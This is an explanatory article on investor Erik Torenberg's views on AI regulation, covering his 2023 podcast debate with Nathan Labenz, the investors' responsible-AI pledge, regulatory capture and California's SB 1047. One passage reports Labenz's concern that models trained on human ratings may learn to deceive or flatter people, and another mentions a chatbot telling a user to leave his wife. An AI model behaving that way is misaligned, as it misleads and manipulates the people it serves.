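# Erik Torenberg on AI Regulation: Self-Regulation, California's SB 1047 and the Little Tech Agenda

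## Who Erik Torenberg is and what kinds of AI rules were in dispute

Erik Torenberg is a technology investor and podcaster. In 2023, he co-hosted The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, while American politicians and AI companies were arguing over how much the government should control the development of powerful AI systems. He argued against giving regulators a foothold, most fully in a November 2023 debate with his co-host, Nathan Labenz. There is no known first-hand statement by him on SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

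Torenberg had spent the previous decade introducing startup founders to one another and to investors. He was the first employee of Product Hunt, a website where people post new technology products and vote on them, according to the biography in World of DaaS's *Erik Torenberg* (2023), a podcast interview. He then founded On Deck, whose fellowship the venture firm NFX describes as a ten-week online programme for people working on their next company, and co-founded the venture firm Village Global. An investor profile on NFX's site dates On Deck to 2015 and Village Global to 2017. His early investments included Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, according to his staff page, Andreessen Horowitz's *Erik Torenberg*. He therefore had a financial interest in AI well before he took a public position on regulating it.

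Torenberg started podcasting as a sideline, hosting Venture Stories while at Village Global. He later turned podcasting into a company, Turpentine, a network of shows for people in particular technology jobs and industries. He co-hosted The Cognitive Revolution and Moment of Zen, a discussion show about technology and politics, and interviewed guests on Upstream. In April 2025 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) bought Turpentine and made him a general partner, as he announced in *Joining a16z*.

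In 2023 Torenberg did not yet work for a16z, but he had long been connected to the firm and was close to Marc Andreessen, who co-founded and ran it. The firm backed Product Hunt in 2014. In Andreessen and Torenberg's *Introducing Erik Torenberg* (2025), Andreessen wrote that the two had spoken nearly every day since 2019. Smith reported in *The group chats that changed America* (2025) that Torenberg also set up private group chats for technology founders and for political argument, and that Andreessen joined some of them.

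### How The Cognitive Revolution worked

The show was Torenberg's idea, and Labenz thanked him for it on air. Labenz had founded Waymark, which makes video-creation software, and had stepped down as chief executive to study AI full time. Their introductory conversation on The Cognitive Revolution, *The Upside and Downside Case for AI*, appeared on 10 February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. Podcast apps list it as *Why AI Will Cause a Cognitive Revolution*.

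Torenberg told listeners that his model was Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. He admired it for explaining the week's events and why they mattered, hosting debates, and following opinions as they changed. The newsletter that introduced The Cognitive Revolution also promised to bring out different opinions, but the choice of guests was narrower. Labenz wanted people "already living in the future", meaning those building products with the newest tools. The hosts told *Insider*, in a write-up on The Cognitive Revolution's web page, that they preferred builders and researchers to "people analyzing from the sidelines". A show that chooses guests this way will hear more from people whom AI rules would bind than from people who would write them.

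In the introductory episode, Torenberg asks questions and Labenz answers at length. Labenz expected AI to give people everywhere a competent doctor who speaks their language, and he thought this required no new scientific breakthrough. He also thought people were right to worry about catastrophe. His main reason was that developers train models partly on human ratings, so a model learns to produce whatever earns a high rating. Because people are fallible in predictable ways, a flattering or false answer will sometimes earn the highest rating, and a model could learn to deceive people by being trained to please them. Labenz doubted that anyone could yet look inside a model well enough to catch this.

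Neither man proposed a law. The closest either came to a policy demand was Labenz's wish that the leading companies would share more of their safety work.

After that, Labenz did most of the interviews and preparation, which for GPT-4 included months of testing before its release. In the show's standard opening, he introduced himself as "joined by my cohost, Erik Torenberg", even in episodes where Torenberg does not speak. Torenberg's name on an episode is therefore not evidence that he took part in it or agreed with it. Apple's page for *The Cognitive Revolution* still described both men as interviewers in September 2025. Pod Engine's 2026 directory entry for the show lists 405 episodes and names Labenz and Prakash Narayanan as hosts, but still includes Torenberg in the credit line.

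### Four kinds of rule

"AI regulation" covered several quite different proposals in 2023, and an objection that is strong against one of them can be weak against another.

Licensing is the most demanding kind of rule. A developer needs government permission before building or releasing a model, and the government can refuse. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate for a licensing rule in May 2023.

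A reporting duty leaves the decision with the developer but requires it to tell the government what it is doing. The American example is the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, a few weeks before Torenberg's debate with Labenz. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models with possible military or criminal uses. Companies had to report their plans for training models and how they protected that training, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model do harm.

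Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its maximum, would need 10^6 seconds, a little under twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, so they would take longer. A small startup adapting someone else's model was far below both general thresholds. The reporting provisions did not require a company to wait for an answer before it trained or released a model.

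Under liability rules, a developer can release what it likes, but a court can make it pay if the product hurts someone. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that would have let private citizens sue AI companies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill in which Senate negotiators sought a duty of care for AI firms, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. A firm that neglects this duty can face legal action. The draft would also override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption.

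Voluntary commitments are promises that carry no legal penalty if broken. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, protect unreleased model weights from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. This is close to self-regulation, in which an industry sets and applies its own standards, except that the government requested and announced these promises.

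The four approaches differ in how much they burden a developer that never harms anyone. Under licensing, the developer has to wait for approval and may be refused. A reporting duty takes staff time and makes it disclose some information it would otherwise keep secret. Under liability, it may only need to buy insurance and take more care, and under a voluntary promise it decides how much to spend. Licensing is hardest on small firms, which is why so much of the argument about gatekeeping focused on it.

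### The licensing proposals and what became of them

Altman made his proposal to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He wanted safety standards, independent audits and a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He added that he did not want to slow down smaller startups or open-source projects. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, asked for a safety review before wide release, like the one drugs go through. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men and wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, a position that opponents of licensing often repeated later.

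Later that month Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also proposed requiring licences for highly capable models and the data centres that run them. In September the Blumenthal–Hawley framework proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced general-purpose models.

Two of these proposals came from companies that would have been the first to need a licence. Altman's exemption for small firms is evidence against the simplest suspicion, that he wanted to shut out startups already in the market. Licensing could still favour incumbents, because a successful startup would eventually reach the threshold, and by then the agency would have spent years dealing mainly with the incumbents. Economists call this danger regulatory capture, when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public.

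Congress did not enact licensing in the next two years, and Biden's order left it out. The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Trump's order of June 2026 put the refusal in writing. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as printed in the Federal Register, states that this section does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service pointed out the obvious weakness that a major developer can decline to take part. It also noted that the same administration had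 required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which suggests that the government can still stop a model without a licensing system.

By the autumn of 2026, proposals for stronger control were back in Congress. The Senate draft of September would let the federal government block unsafe models. Developers could release a model unless the government objected, whereas under a licensing system they would have to wait for approval. The Ban Superintelligence Act goes further and would require permits. Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders are promoting it. Wilkins reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) that it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with authority to decide which work counts as "advanced" and who may do it. Penalties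 would run to 20 years in prison. Wilkins thought it uncertain whether moderate Democrats would support the bill. Torenberg's 2023 objections were to weaker proposals than those now before Congress.

### How much weight his words can bear

Torenberg talks about AI mostly as an interviewer, a role in which he says many things he does not believe. The best evidence of his opinions is therefore the claims he makes in his own voice and defends when challenged. The November 2023 debate contains many of these, though people in a debate tend to put things more strongly than they otherwise would. The introductory episode contains very few. In it, he remarks that the public hears a lot from "doomers", people who expect AI to end in disaster, and not much from anyone describing a utopia. This is an opinion about which views get heard, and it doesn't establish whether he thinks the doomers are right.

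Torenberg summarizes other people's views well enough that his summaries need more care, since they can be mistaken for his own opinions. In the same episode, he described the investor Peter Thiel's complaint that AI researchers had once been idealists but had become frightened and passive, and that society as a whole had lost faith in technology in the same way. He attributed the complaint to Thiel throughout and asked Labenz to respond, but without its first few words the passage would sound like Torenberg's own belief. Labenz agreed with Thiel about subways and bridges but not about AI, and said that Altman, for one, was hardly passive. Torenberg then asked whether the charge might fit Facebook or Google better, which suggests that he saw some merit in the complaint but is too little evidence to conclude more.

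Torenberg's questions to guests show even less about his own views. He asked Labenz both what the doomers miss and what they get right, which a host can ask without having a view himself. Letting a guest's opinion go unchallenged doesn't mean he shares it, either. Smith quotes Andreessen telling Torenberg on a podcast that private chats had flourished because censorship kept people from speaking in public. That claim is Andreessen's, but a similar one can be attributed to Torenberg, who told Smith that people in 2020 had felt "a monoculture on social media".

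The firm's positions are the easiest to attribute to Torenberg by mistake. In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda*, which called bad government policy the number one threat to startups. Torenberg did not sign it, and he joined the firm more than nine months later. Since then he has had a partner's interest in the firm's success. That is a reason to examine his arguments closely, but not to attribute to him opinions he has not expressed. A notice on the firm's website says that podcasts and posts give the views of the individuals quoted and not those of a16z.

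Bylines there are no more reliable than the podcast credits for telling who said what. *Introducing Erik Torenberg* lists both Torenberg and Andreessen as authors, but the "I" who praises Torenberg is Andreessen throughout. *Is AI Slowing Down?* (2025) credits Labenz and Torenberg as co-authors, but it is an interview that Torenberg hosted with Labenz as the guest.

Torenberg ran his political chats on Signal, where members can set messages to delete automatically. If he argued about AI policy there, probably only the people in the chat know what he said.

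## His 2023 argument against giving regulators a foothold

Torenberg's fullest known statement on AI regulation comes in the last twenty-five minutes of The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Discourse Deranged*. The show's website dates the episode to 1 January 1970, a software default, but the hosts probably recorded it between 14 and 17 November 2023. They discuss a pledge that venture investors published on the 14th, and Labenz isn't sure whether Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, still sits on OpenAI's board. D'Angelo's seat became big news on the 17th, when the board fired Sam Altman.

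Labenz spent most of the episode on a different complaint. A small Google DeepMind study had found that a toy model trained on straight lines and sine curves could not handle the two added together. People on Twitter shared this as proof that language models cannot apply what they have learned to new kinds of problem. Within days someone repeated the experiment with some noise in the training data, and the model could handle the combination. Labenz suspected that many of the people sharing the study opposed regulation and therefore wanted AI to look weak. He wanted people to work out what AI can do before arguing about how to respond, and he saw the reaction to the investors' pledge as another example of the same problem.

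### The investors' pledge

The pledge came from Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit co-founded by Hemant Taneja, who runs the venture firm General Catalyst. More than 35 venture firms and about 15 other companies signed it. They promised to set up internal governance for responsible AI, document their systems and be suitably open about them, forecast risks and benefits, audit and test products, and keep improving them in response to feedback. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended the launch in San Francisco, and her department had given the nonprofit feedback. Nobody would enforce the promises, but the nonprofit's director, Gaurab Bansal, hoped that founders and investors would hold each other to them, according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups*.

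The signatories had commercial reasons. Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital said in Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023) that he wanted customers to feel comfortable enough with AI to adopt it widely. In his announcement, which Labenz read aloud, Taneja also gave a political reason. He described President Biden's executive order on AI as mostly reporting requirements so far, but feared it could turn into regulation that slowed American companies down. He thought investors had a better chance of preventing that by cooperating with Washington and holding themselves to account.

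Other investors were scathing. Andreessen reposted the announcement with the words "Absolutely not", according to GovTech's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles with Federal Backing*. Balaji Srinivasan, an investor Torenberg considers a friend, objected to the pledge's "philosophy of capitulation" and promised to fight government control over computing power. People on X joked that the signatories made a useful list of investors to avoid. Ben's Bites' newsletter item *Responsible Innovation Lab* repeated the joke and also complained about vague definitions and a lack of optimism.

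Labenz had not signed the pledge either. Nobody had asked him, and he dislikes signing statements that he then has to defend. But he thought the pledge's contents were common sense. His own company's software writes video scripts, and the worst it could produce was something racist or abusive, so he thought it needed some testing, but less than a leading lab's model. He said Microsoft had released its Bing chatbot nine months earlier without enough testing, and it had told a user to leave his wife.

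Both hosts associated the critics with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that favours faster technological progress and opposes most limits on AI. Torenberg knew its arguments well. In March 2023 he had taken part in Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), a long debate between Labenz and two of the movement's pseudonymous founders. The show notes list topics he raised in November, including the mishandling of nuclear power and the hidden harms of dwelling on downsides. They don't record who made which point, so they don't show what he thought in March.

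### From a voluntary pledge to a gatekeeper

Labenz asked Torenberg to explain the hostility. "The concern here is that this is a Trojan horse or a wedge", he answered, for a governing body that would gain first the credibility and then the legal power to decide who may innovate. He spent most of this first answer describing what other people feared, and ended by saying that he had made his point about why people were concerned. His wording doesn't show whether he shared the concern.

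The fear had some basis. In Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023), a senior Commerce Department official said that commitments of this kind "can serve as a bridge to regulation". Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the larger AI companies likewise intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The investors backed the same promises as the officials but also wanted to head off top-down regulation, Axios reported, and Taneja told MeriTalk that his aim was "less about regulation" than about self-regulation and trust.

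But giving regulators a foothold could lead to many kinds of rules, and Torenberg gave no reason to expect it to end in a body that picks who may innovate. Labenz replied that there was no law or even a policy proposal to discuss, and that the only federal requirement was a "toe in the water". He estimated that it would affect five to ten companies in the following year, and said they only had to tell the government what they were doing. The order asked for rather more detail than that, but he was right that nobody needed permission. Almost three years later, Congress had still not enacted licensing. Torenberg's side could reply that licensing failed because people like them fought it, and the record isn't enough to show whether that's true.

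The pledge could also restrict startups without any new law. By February 2024, more than 100 venture funds and other technology organizations had signed it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *AI Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development* (2024). The law firm expected signatories to ask startups for testing plans and evidence of internal governance before investing, and to push other investors towards similar standards. A founder who couldn't supply these might find it harder to raise money. Torenberg did not raise this possibility. It is milder than a government veto because a founder can go to another investor.

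### The lessons of social media and the early web

Torenberg used social media as his historical example. He said the people who built those companies had been apologetic and naive, and as a result lost the moral argument and were "absolutely dominated" by regulators over censorship. Their opponents, in which he included the *New York Times*, never examined themselves in the same way, he said. He concluded that making reasonable concessions to unreasonable opponents only leads them to demand more.

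His history is doubtful, at least for the United States. During the 2010s, Congress passed very few laws on what social media companies could publish, and it kept the 1996 provision that shields them from most lawsuits over users' posts. Officials, journalists and advertisers did press the companies to remove material, which may be what he meant. Supporters of the pledge drew the opposite lesson from the same decade. Confino (2023), in *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage "responsible" AI use*, blamed a lack of early scrutiny for lost privacy and the spread of misinformation, and Farshchi thought the companies had failed to put safety first. Labenz, who claimed no expertise on the subject, expected AI to be far more disruptive than social media and thought it would bring a heavier government response if the industry appeared not to care.

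Torenberg also borrowed a thought experiment from Andreessen, in which a governing body in the 1990s decided who could start a website and everyone had to register first. Much of what people built on the web might never have existed, because it depended on permissionless innovation, the freedom to release something new without prior approval. Labenz answered that no such body had existed in the 1990s and none existed now, so the critics were reacting to a bad decision that nobody had made. He also rejected a similar comparison with databases by Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. Labenz said that a database is an inert tool, while AI systems were beginning to plan, reason and use other tools.

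The web comparison is a strong argument against requiring everyone who builds with AI to have a licence. It is much weaker against duties that apply only to the few companies training the largest models, because most people who start a website are very unlike those companies.

Torenberg then described the dispute as a war. He said that some people who want regulation act in good faith, while others want to capture the regulator or think capitalism is evil, and will "use your good norms against you". He argued that moderates lose because they feel bound by principles that extremists ignore. As an example of a political agenda, he mentioned a responsible-AI group's support for Palestine, though he couldn't remember whose group it was and called the point a distraction. Labenz replied, "It's only a war if everybody involved thinks it's a war". He pointed to surveys in which the public, including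 voters of both parties, wanted government action on AI. He thought technologists would bring on the heavy regulation they feared if they attacked their own colleagues for publishing best practices.

### What research on regulatory capture supports

Torenberg called the mixed motives behind regulation "the Baptist and the bootleggers thing". The phrase comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who wrote in 1983 about laws that ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support such a law for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. Politicians can accept the bootleggers' help while citing the Baptists' moral reasons. Torenberg's version is looser, because someone who thinks capitalism is evil may be wrong but isn't a bootlegger, since they make no money from the rule.

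The standard account of capture is George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries seek regulation because the state can give them things they can't get for themselves, above all control over who may enter the market. They tend to win because each company stands to gain a lot from a favourable rule, while each customer loses too little to organize against it. In his data on American states in the 1930s, limits on the weight of trucks were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railways had less to lose from competition. Later scholars argued that capture can also happen because regulators depend on companies for technical information, hope to work for them later, or come to see the world as they do.

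The history of American airlines closely matches what Torenberg fears. From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, and it let no new company join the major carriers. An AI licensing agency would have the same power over which companies could enter the market, and it would have to license the companies that know the most about the largest models.

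Capture can also leave the public with too little protection. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call it "corrosive capture" when an industry weakens rules or their enforcement. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. For a 2024 study, Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts about capture in AI policy. The experts worried mainly that companies' influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. The route they mentioned most often was agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider.

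Carpenter also says that anyone alleging capture must first show what policy would serve the public, that actual policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and plausibly caused it. The investors' pledge does not meet this test because it had not changed any policy. It is also hard to identify a bootlegger. A person close to the project told Confino that the organizers had concentrated on startups so that AI rules would not favour the biggest companies, though a critic might point out that Meta's chief ethicist sat on the working group, according to Responsible Innovation Labs' *Responsible AI Coalition*.

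The research therefore gives Torenberg good reason to fear licensing, but much less reason to fear a reporting duty, which keeps nobody out of the market. It also doesn't support leaving industries alone in general, because an industry that talks officials out of a useful rule has captured policy too.

### Lives saved and lives lost

In his second long answer, Torenberg spoke more in his own voice and argued that people will always find it easier to fear a new technology than to welcome it. When a self-driving car kills someone, everyone can see the victim, but the people who are alive because a computer was driving never find out. He said the same is true of a drug that reaches patients late. He thought Taneja's philosophy of "responsible" technology made this worse by saying too little about why technology is good. In his view, a call for responsible self-driving cars can give people who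 want to get rid of them a justification, even if it sounds harmless, so anyone who makes one should keep repeating how many lives the cars will save. He thought e/acc was trying to correct this imbalance, as Andreessen had in the manifesto he published that October.

Labenz had opened the episode with figures that support this argument. They came from a study by Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, and the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars led to no claims for bodily injury over 3.8 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Human drivers led to 1.11 such claims per million miles, or about four over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of seeing no claims would be about 1.5 per cent. Labenz wasn't sure how often staff had helped the cars remotely, but he wanted the cars on the roads. He also wanted people without a doctor to have GPT-4's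 medical opinions straight away.

He drew a different conclusion. If a self-driving company responded to a fatal accident by telling the public that some people would die and that it refused to set any standards, he said, it would be "out of business in two seconds". Events in California a few weeks earlier support him. In October 2023 the state suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's competitor Cruise after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian. The state also accused Cruise of withholding video of the accident. Waymo kept its permits and continued to carry passengers, so requiring permission had not stopped the technology that both hosts admired.

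Torenberg also mentioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half after Congress required proof that drugs work, though others dispute how much of the fall the law caused. People blame officials for approving dangerous drugs but rarely for delaying good ones. But the benefits of caution are also hard to see. Around 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, and most of the Americans she protected never knew it. Torenberg is right that people overlook benefits they can't see, but this alone doesn't show whether a particular rule is too strict.

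### What he conceded

Labenz had argued that the industry could best prevent regulation by showing that it had the problem under control. Torenberg replied, "I support self regulation". He agreed that it could avert "ham handed" law and suggested that e/acc supporters publish their own standards. He also said he liked Taneja and thought he did good work. An undated General Catalyst announcement listed Village Global, the venture firm Torenberg had co-founded, as a member of Responsible Innovation Labs. The list does not mention Torenberg, and membership did not mean signing the AI pledge.

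After these concessions, his remaining objection was mainly about who should speak for the industry. The critics considered Taneja "too European" and too negative about technology, and Torenberg said he sympathized with them on this. That objection is quite different from the Trojan horse argument. If voluntary standards are dangerous because regulators can build on them, then standards from e/acc would be dangerous too, and Torenberg did not explain why the author's attitude would make the difference. One possible answer is that e/acc would offer its standards as a substitute for law, while Taneja had consulted the government about his.

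Torenberg also criticized his own side's methods. He agreed with Labenz that it had been "more about vibes than concrete arguments" and had failed to reassure people who might otherwise support it. He wanted it to argue from the history of social media, nuclear power and the FDA, and from public choice theory, which studies politicians and officials as people who pursue their own interests. He also wanted it to admit that every option is frightening, but argue that regulating too much is more dangerous than regulating too little. He offered this as advice on persuasion, but nothing else in the debate suggests that he disagreed with the argument.

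His examples don't all illustrate the same problem. Capture means that regulators are too close to an industry, while critics of the FDA and of American nuclear regulation usually complain that officials are too cautious. Nuclear regulation has drawn both complaints. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because the agency was promoting the industry it regulated, and critics have since accused its successor of making new reactors too expensive to build. Public choice theory also applies to companies and their investors, who have their own reasons to write weak standards. Anyone who takes the theory seriously should therefore ask what happens when a company breaks its own standard, a question Torenberg did not address.

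Outsiders continued to group him with the accelerationists. In April 2024 the hosts of Bankless (2024), the podcast he had taken as his model, invited him to debate the investor Haseeb Qureshi. They described Torenberg as someone who "tends toward the e/acc side" and favours lighter regulation.

### The question about product liability

Labenz's last challenge involved the courts rather than a regulator. American law already holds manufacturers liable for products that hurt people, and he asked whether the critics would accept the same for AI, "especially if we have nothing to worry about". He suspected that liability explained some of the anger at the pledge. Courts can judge a company's care by what experts in its field consider reasonable, so if the industry recognized a set of best practices, an injured person could cite them against a company that had ignored them.

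This question was harder for Torenberg's position than the earlier ones. Liability leaves a developer free to release its product, so fear of a gatekeeper is not a reason to oppose it. Other reasons are that large companies can afford lawyers and insurance more easily than startups can, and that a developer may not foresee what strangers will do with its model. The law was also less settled than Labenz implied, because American courts had often hesitated to treat software as a product. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide.

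Torenberg began his reply with "I agree with you", agreeing that the critics argued badly, and then moved straight to the dangers of regulation. He never said whether AI companies should face product liability. Labenz had addressed that question to the critics in general, naming Srinivasan, Sinofsky and several others, so Torenberg may not have thought he was expected to answer it. He offered to invite them onto the show to continue the conversation.

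## How his arguments bear on California's SB 1047

Torenberg has made no known public statement about SB 1047, so there is no sound basis for calling him a supporter or an opponent. His 2023 arguments are still worth testing against the bill, because it would have turned promises much like those in the investors' pledge into legal requirements.

The closest Torenberg is known to have come to the subject is Upstream's *E56* (2024), released on 26 April. In it, Labenz interviews Brian Chau, a machine learning engineer who had founded the Alliance for the Future to bring a more optimistic view of AI to Washington, and then talks with Torenberg. The show notes list executive orders, accountability and open models among the topics, but not the California bill, and they don't record what Torenberg said. By late May, Chau's group had issued a call to action on the bill, according to the notes for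 another podcast episode, *California Comes for AI w/ Brian Chau & Dean Ball* (2024). Torenberg's choice of guest is weak evidence of his view, especially as another show on his network ran an interview with the bill's author two weeks later.

### What the final bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Legislature passed it at the end of August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million.

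The bill's central duty was to take reasonable care that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not.

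Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety plan, and publish the plan with secrets removed. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year. A senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company had to report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Employees could take safety concerns to the state without retaliation. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, not to copies other people had downloaded.

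SB 1047 would have let developers decide for themselves whether their models were safe enough, and they would not have needed a licence or an agency's approval to train or release them. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but to block one, the Attorney General would have had to go to court.

Earlier versions of the bill were closer to what Torenberg had feared. In the spring, it also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, which left developers unsure whether the law applied to them. It would have created a Frontier Model Division, funded by fees and fines on AI companies, and developers who misled the division risked prosecution for perjury. By the end of August, the Legislature had dropped these provisions, along with rules on cloud computing prices. It had also replaced the requirement of "reasonable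 assurance" of safety with reasonable care, a standard courts already apply in negligence cases.

Anthropic was behind many of the last amendments, according to *Guide to SB 1047*, a close reading by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. So a company that the bill would regulate helped soften it. People who worry about weak regulation may see that as capture, but it did not make the market harder for newcomers to enter.

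### A $2 million startup and a $200 million laboratory

Suppose cloud computing costs $1 for every 10^18 operations. A laboratory that spends $200 million on training uses 2 × 10^26 operations, and the bill covers its model. The laboratory publishes the weights, and a startup spends $2 million fine-tuning a copy for use in hospitals. The startup uses 2 × 10^24 operations, which is a fifteenth of the computing threshold for counting as a developer under the bill, and it spends a fifth of the dollar threshold.

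The bill gives the startup none of a developer's duties, so it doesn't have to write a safety plan, hire an auditor or tell the state that it exists, though ordinary law still applies to it. The laboratory has to do everything described above. If it violates the law and the violation hurts someone or creates an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty can reach 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, which here is $20 million. For a later violation the limit is 30 per cent, or $60 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, so the laboratory could pay much more.

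Cheaper computing would not have brought the startup under the bill. If the price halved, 10^26 operations would cost only $50 million, and a model would need 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill covered it.

So no state official would have decided whether the startup could innovate, but it could still have suffered indirectly, because the laboratory might have stopped publishing its weights. Dean Ball, a policy researcher then at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* that Meta would be legally responsible for the vast majority of fine-tuned versions of its next open model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups that sponsored the bill, answered that Meta would have to show it had taken reasonable care, given what it could foresee, but would not have to guarantee what strangers did.

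Read literally, the bill's poorly worded definition of a "derivative" leaves out fine-tuned copies that cost less than $10 million to make, although both men assumed that such copies counted. The laboratory would have had reason to worry either way, because its safety plan had to explain how it tested for dangerous modifications. The best argument that the bill could have hurt startups is that a private company might withdraw a product they relied on to protect itself from lawsuits. Torenberg's argument was different, because he feared an official who could refuse permission.

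### Was the bill the foothold he had warned about?

The bill supports one part of his Trojan horse argument, because it built on voluntary standards. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener defended it as a "light-touch" measure in line with safety commitments that companies had already made voluntarily. The bill would also have let a court compare a developer's safety plan with those of its competitors, and required the state to consider self-regulatory standards when writing rules for auditors. The legislature passed it less than a year after Torenberg's debate with Labenz, but the bill would not have created a body to choose who could innovate, the outcome he described.

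Ball objected that such a body might grow out of the bill later. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, recorded in May 2024, he predicted that professions threatened by AI, such as medicine and law, would use a central regulator to keep AI out of their fields. He also disliked the plan to fund the Frontier Model Division from the companies it supervised, because its staff would depend on those companies for their salaries and legislators would find it harder to cut its budget if the danger turned out to be small. Calvin replied that the division could not issue licences or make rules, but Ball pointed out that a recent amendment let it change the computing threshold.

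By August the division was gone, and Ball called the bill "very much improved" but still opposed it. The division's remaining work had passed to California's Government Operations Agency, which he compared to a back office for personnel and IT. He thought the agency's guidance could become "soft law", which companies feel they have to follow even though it isn't binding. Its rules for auditors would have been binding. Ball argued that if they required auditors to inspect how people used a model, for example, the developer of an open model could never pass, because it can't see what people do with their downloaded copies.

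That example is the most plausible way SB 1047 could have led to the gatekeeper Torenberg feared, since a technical rule about audits could in effect have banned open release. As some protection against this, the bill required a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's rules. One seat was for someone from the open-source community, and members could not have a financial interest in a company the board supervised. Labenz told listeners that the board had been "entirely removed", but it is in the text the Legislature passed. The agency could have changed the computing thresholds every year, but not the $100 million and $10 million minimums, so officials could not have extended the law to the $2 million startup unless the Legislature amended it.

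Ball also worried that an ambitious prosecutor might bring an unusual case after a cyberattack, and that one judge's opinion would then set the standard for the whole country. Labenz had raised the question of liability in 2023, and Torenberg had left it unanswered. Calvin thought AI companies already owed the public reasonable care. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that companies were wrong to think that working in software protected them from being sued. Ball accepted that the law was uncertain, but noted that people rarely win negligence cases against software makers, and he thought this was one reason the industry had done so well. SB 1047 would have settled much of this uncertainty against the developers of the largest models.

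Calvin responded to the fear of a growing regulator by arguing that refusing a modest law could lead to a much worse one. He expected that if a frightening model appeared with no law in place, a few national security officials would write the rules quickly and in secret, as with the Patriot Act. Ball agreed that this was the main risk of waiting, but he wanted more evidence that AI was about to become dramatically more powerful. AI has since advanced quickly enough to weaken that reason for delay, but this progress doesn't address his doubts about the agency.

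### The Cognitive Revolution and the a16z campaign

On The Cognitive Revolution, the show Torenberg had co-founded, Labenz hosted two panels on the bill with Ball and Calvin and interviewed Wiener about open models, penalties and outside testing. By late August Labenz had decided in its favor, saying, "If I were the governor, I would sign the bill." His one remaining criticism was that the $10 million fine-tuning threshold was too high, which he thought was unfair to Meta and too lenient on companies that build applications.

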